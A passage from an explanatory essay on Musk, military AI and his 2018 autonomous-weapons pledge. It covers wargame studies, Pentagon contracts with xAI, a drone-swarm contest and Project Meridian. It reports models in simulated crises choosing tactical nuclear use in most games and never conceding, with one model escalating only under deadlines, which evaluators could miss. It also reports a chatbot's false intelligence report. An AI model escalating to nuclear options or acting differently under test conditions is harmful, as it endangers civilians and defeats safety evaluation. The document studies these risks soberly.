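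On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then acted at the same time. Their actions could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that escalated them by up to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, while the other twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns.

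| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

The win counts leave out the games that models played against themselves.

Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or a withdrawal. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 6.9 percent of the time. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the opponent, which backed down after only a quarter of them.

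Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model, but when there was a deadline it reached the nuclear level in every game and won most of them. A safety test that covered only the open-ended games would have missed this change.

Payne counts three cases of all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and the main text attributes both cases to accidents that escalated a lesser action to all-out war, although some footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose it.

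The 95 percent figure appears to cover every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher-ranked actions are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes, so a weapon may have been used in fewer than 95 percent of the games.

The rules also favoured escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and enough territory won the game. A threat against cities had its full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. A concession was therefore close to a losing move, so the absence of concessions is less surprising than Payne suggests.

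In one scenario, which very closely resembles Musk's second post, both models were told that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. In another game with the same scenario, Claude de-escalated, reasoning that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack. So a model can choose to strike first when told that this is the way to survive, but the experiment does not establish how often a model would conclude this without being told.

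Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that he also ran every game in English. That may matter, because some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

A larger test without Payne's scoring rules produced much less nuclear aggression. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, mostly threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

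When the researchers asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. A model that changes its recommendation from one run to the next is dangerous in a crisis, even if it is usually cautious. Seven of the eight models were most inclined to nuclear options when advising North Korea.

### Human control and the Chinese ship

None of these models controlled a real weapon, and most nuclear powers say that none will. In November 2024, US president Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings, whose talks with Tsinghua University contributed to the agreement, calls it an "excellent policy decision". Jensen and colleagues say that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind.

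The statement by Biden and Xi makes Musk's scenario less likely if both countries keep to it, but it includes no way to check that they do. It also covers only the final decision to launch. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to affect how leaders think about war and decide to start one, and an AI can do that without any authority to launch.

An incident in the spring of 2026 illustrates the problem. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), they called off the operation after officials found that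 an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

The evidence supports a more modest claim than the headline of Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the event that almost happened was the boarding of a ship, to which China might have responded in many ways. People, rather than the AI, made the decisions. One person asked the AI a question and passed on the answer, others prepared to act on it, and others discovered the error.

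It is still a more realistic danger than the one Musk described. Humans were in control at every stage, as Biden and Xi had said they should be in nuclear matters, but the false report led to preparations to use force.

### Taking AI from companies

Musk claimed that governments would take companies' AI at gunpoint if they needed to, and that the law would not stop them.

American law already gives the president considerable power over companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require them to fill its orders before anyone else's. Biden used the act in October 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, an order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Taking a model would go much further. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to take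 them, and he gave them back. China's government needs force less, because its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

No government is publicly known to have seized an AI model by force. The closest test so far came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump ordered agencies to stop using the models and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. These measures punished Anthropic but left it in possession of its technology. Musk predicted seizure only "if necessary", and governments can usually buy what they want. His prediction would be properly tested only if a company had something that a government considered indispensable and could not get elsewhere.

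### Musk on slowing down and on China since 2025

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and he founded xAI the same year. In June 2025 he explained the apparent contradiction at an event held by Y Combinator, a start-up investor. He said he had held back from AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real, but had concluded that they were coming with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. Races are hard to stop largely because every competitor can reason this way.

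In January 2026 Musk said on Peter Diamandis's podcast that, on current trends, China would have far more computing power for AI than the rest of the world, citing its rapidly growing electricity supply. If he is right, the United States would be the country that fears a rival's lasting lead, and would therefore have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

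## Musk's statements on drones and his companies' military work after 2018

Musk has spoken about military drones several times since he signed the pledge in 2018, mostly to predict that they will replace crewed aircraft. At an Air Force Association symposium in Florida in February 2020, he said that "the fighter jet era has passed" and that the future was "locally autonomous drone warfare". He added that this was dangerous and not something he wanted, but that it would happen anyway.

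"Locally autonomous" could describe a drone that flies itself when it loses its radio link, or one that also picks its own targets. A tweet Musk posted the same day suggests he meant autonomous flight. He wrote that the F-35, the main American fighter jet, should have to compete with a drone "remote controlled by a human, but with its maneuvers augmented by autonomy". Such an aircraft would not be an autonomous weapon if the human also chose its targets.

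In November 2024 Musk shared a video of a drone swarm, in which software coordinates many drones so that one operator can direct them. He wrote that "some idiots are still building manned fighter jets like the F-35". In another post he called crewed jets "obsolete in the age of drones" and said they would just get pilots killed. He did not say in either post who should choose the drones' targets.

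The Pentagon only partly agrees with Musk. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said in September 2026 that the armed forces need "both quality and quantity", according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that Hegseth compared expensive weapons to bolts of lightning and masses of cheap drones to steady wind and rain.

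In 2023 Musk was also willing to set conditions on a military customer. That February, SpaceX said it had restricted Ukraine's ability to control drones through Starlink, its satellite internet service. Musk wrote that the company would not "enable escalation of conflict that may lead to WW3". The pledge on autonomous weapons did not require this restriction, because the drones had human pilots.

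### Grok on military networks

SpaceX has worked for the US military for years, mainly on rockets and satellites. Musk moved into military AI through xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million to bring its AI into military systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. Days before xAI received its contract, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

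On 12 January 2026 Musk hosted Hegseth at SpaceX's rocket factory in Texas. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, later that month. The platform already offered Google's Gemini to about three million people. Hegseth also promised that leading AI models would soon run on every unclassified and classified military network.

According to the official Department of War transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Musk gave a short welcome about manufacturing and making *Star Trek* real. Hegseth then gave a long speech on military technology. He said military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

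Hegseth said that anyone who talks to Musk, his host, long enough will hear from him how important hypersonic weapons and long-range drones are.

Like Musk in 2017, Hegseth assumed that nations are racing one another in AI, but he treated the race as a reason to accept more risk. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, accepting more risk makes disaster more likely for everyone. It could still be the right choice if falling behind were worse than an accident, but that depends on how unreliable the AI is and what the Pentagon lets it do.

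Hegseth also said in the speech that the Pentagon would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", and he created a team that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the Pentagon uses securely and within the law, and added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

### The drone swarm contest

A day after the speech, the Pentagon opened a contest for software to command drone swarms, with prizes of up to $100 million. The organisers were the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, the Navy, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That group belongs to US Special Operations Command and continues part of Replicator, a Biden administration programme to produce thousands of expendable drones.

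The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the product as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Each drone or robot boat currently needs a specially trained pilot. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to command whole formations of air, ground and water vehicles in plain English.

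Coordinating a military drone swarm is harder than running a drone light show. According to DroneDJ (2026), a drone news site, the drones in a show typically follow programmed routes under central control, whereas those in a military swarm have to share information and adapt as the situation changes.

The organisers planned five phases over six months. Competitors would begin with software alone and later test it on real vehicles. The Pentagon's descriptions of the later work include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets these phrases as covering target acquisition and, ultimately, engagement. A defence official said at the launch that the interaction between people and machines would directly affect how lethal the systems were.

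SpaceX and xAI, which announced their merger in early February 2026, were among the competitors, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg called the entry "a new and potentially controversial departure" for Musk and contrasted it with his earlier opposition to "new tools for killing people", a phrase from the 2015 letter.

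Among the contestants, SpaceX and xAI were reportedly collaborating on the entire project, while OpenAI took part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and restricted its contribution to functions such as voice control. OpenAI ruled out using its technology to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets.

Several defence officials also wanted a limit of this kind, telling Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control how the drones behave. Translation and control may be hard to separate in practice. An order to "attack the two trucks by the bridge" already names the targets, so the software only has to convert it into coordinates. But if the order is "clear the ridge", something has to decide what on the ridge counts as a target, and a language model could make that decision while translating.

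As of early December 2026, no known public reports name a winner or say how SpaceX and xAI did. In the latest official news, on 19 November, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes the contest in the past tense, which suggests the evaluation is over. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's work on uncrewed systems, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

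In September, the Pentagon announced winners in a different competition, its Drone Dominance Program, which tests small drones in rounds called Gauntlets and then buys them. The department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the successful vendors in the second round, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The swarm contest, by contrast, was for the software that would command the drones.

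### The dispute with Anthropic and the terms xAI accepted

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to make their models available on classified networks without the usual restrictions. Anthropic held out for guarantees against domestic surveillance and against autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon replied that it could use commercial AI in any way US law allowed, regardless of the manufacturer's guidelines.

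Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the swarm contest during these talks. The company presumably thought it could help command a swarm without violating its own limits on autonomous weapons. The talks failed, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from commercial dealings with Anthropic, which probably left the company little chance of taking part in a Pentagon contest.

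xAI accepted what Anthropic had refused. Axios reported in February 2026 that Musk's company had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

That condition excludes very little for autonomous weapons, because American law does not prohibit them. The main constraint is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of some weapons before development and fielding. The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The team Hegseth set up in January might be able to waive parts of it, since the team's powers extend to requirements that are not in statute.

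Letting a company set its own limits on military use also has drawbacks. Officers can't base plans on software whose maker may object during a war, and elected governments have a better claim than executives to decide how a country defends itself. But the pledge asked its signatories to refuse certain work regardless of what their governments decided. By accepting any lawful use, xAI appears to have given up the most obvious way to keep Grok out of an autonomous weapon.

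### Project Meridian and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. Musk co-directs it with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars*, the study covers every place where people might fight in future, "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier" (the space between the Earth and the Moon). In his commissioning memo, Hegseth names AI, autonomy, directed energy, robotics and biotechnology as the fields that will change war. The directors are to identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need, and to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them.

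Their findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex. A team of academic, policy and industry experts will support them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, will commission the work through a partner organisation not named in the memo.

In the same speech, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last created one, for space, in 2019. A four-star officer will lead the new command, which will have its own budget and purchasing authority. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon first needs legislation from Congress. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service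 secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

Musk has no announced role in the command, but his companies could supply it. Until the command exists, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it. One of the team's two leaders is Strasiser, who spoke for the swarm software in November, so software from the contest could reach the command through him.

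The objection to Meridian is that its directors have a financial interest in its conclusions. Turse complains in The Intercept that the Pentagon is letting "tech titans" and arms suppliers plan the future of the armed forces. The memo's list of fields supports the objection. A conclusion that the United States must prepare to fight near the Moon would favour a company that builds rockets, and a conclusion that the country needs more AI and autonomy would favour both xAI and Anduril.

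Critics of the new command are more worried about oversight. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, told Turse that the command's purpose is to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". Hegseth had suggested testing weapons on real battlefields whenever feasible. A former Pentagon official expected "a fiasco financially".

Before Turse's article appeared, Hegseth had said that Meridian was "not about developing new strategies or new policies", only about identifying the domains to conquer and the capabilities to master. This partly answers the charge of self-interest, but the conflict remains because contractors sell capabilities. A better defence is that few people outside the industry know what the technology can do. The directors could also disclose their interests or recuse themselves from parts of the study, but Meridian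 has no known public rules on this. Musk is not known to have replied to the objection.

### Whether this work breaks the pledge

In the 2018 pledge, Musk promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

The swarm contest is the most likely breach of Musk's pledge. The pledge covers development, so SpaceX's work would count even if the company didn't win or sell anything. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Musk's companies worked on the whole project, and its last phases extend to engaging targets. SpaceX is not known to have signed the pledge, but Musk did, and he runs the company.

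His defenders can reply that a swarm under human command is not an autonomous weapon. When an operator picks out two trucks and the software decides only which drones to send and by what route, a human has selected the targets, as the pledge requires. An order to find and destroy any vehicle that enters an area would violate the pledge. The same software could probably carry out both orders, and the public description of the contest does not rule out either.

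Strasiser's phrase about the operator being "at the center" leaves open whether the operator chooses the targets, because a person can command a swarm without doing so. If one operator directs 50 drones and each finds a possible target within the same five minutes, the operator has an average of six seconds to consider each target. At that rate approval may become a formality, and a commander in a hurry has good reason to drop the approval step.

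The other entrants' conduct supports both sides. Anthropic entered while refusing to let its AI control autonomous weapons without adequate oversight, so it cannot have thought that every part of the contest amounted to building such a weapon. But OpenAI saw a need to exclude target selection and weapons integration from its share of the work, and SpaceX and xAI reportedly made no such exclusion.

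Grok's current uses on military networks are weaker evidence that Musk has broken his promise not to support autonomous weapons. Much of the work on a platform like GenAI.mil is office work, and a general-purpose chatbot supports such weapons only in the sense that a word processor does. The terms are a more serious problem, because after Musk made the promise, his company agreed to let the Pentagon put Grok into an autonomous weapon without asking him. That is not yet a breach, but whether the promise is kept now depends on what the Pentagon chooses to do.

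Musk's appointment to Project Meridian does not by itself break the pledge either, because the project is a study, but his recommendations could. His instructions are to name the weapons that troops will need and to say how to start developing them, with autonomy on the list. If the report in January calls for weapons that choose their own targets, it will be very hard to argue that he does not support their development. The report could instead recommend autonomous navigation and require that people choose the targets, which would be consistent with both the pledge and his 2020 tweet.

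A breach of the pledge's wording is plausible but unproven, because the public does not know what SpaceX and xAI submitted or how their software would divide decisions between the operator and the drones. Their participation is harder to reconcile with the pledge's purpose. Its organisers hoped to stigmatise this kind of work, and Musk, one of its best-known signatories, now leads a company that competed to do very similar work.

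Musk is not known to have explained publicly how he reconciles the pledge with his companies' military work, or to have said that he has changed his mind about the pledge. The closest he has come was in 2025, when he said he went into AI and humanoid robots because they were coming with or without him. He had talked about drone warfare in much the same way in 2020. That reasoning would explain why his companies entered the contest, but it would also excuse any signatory who expected someone else to build the weapons anyway.
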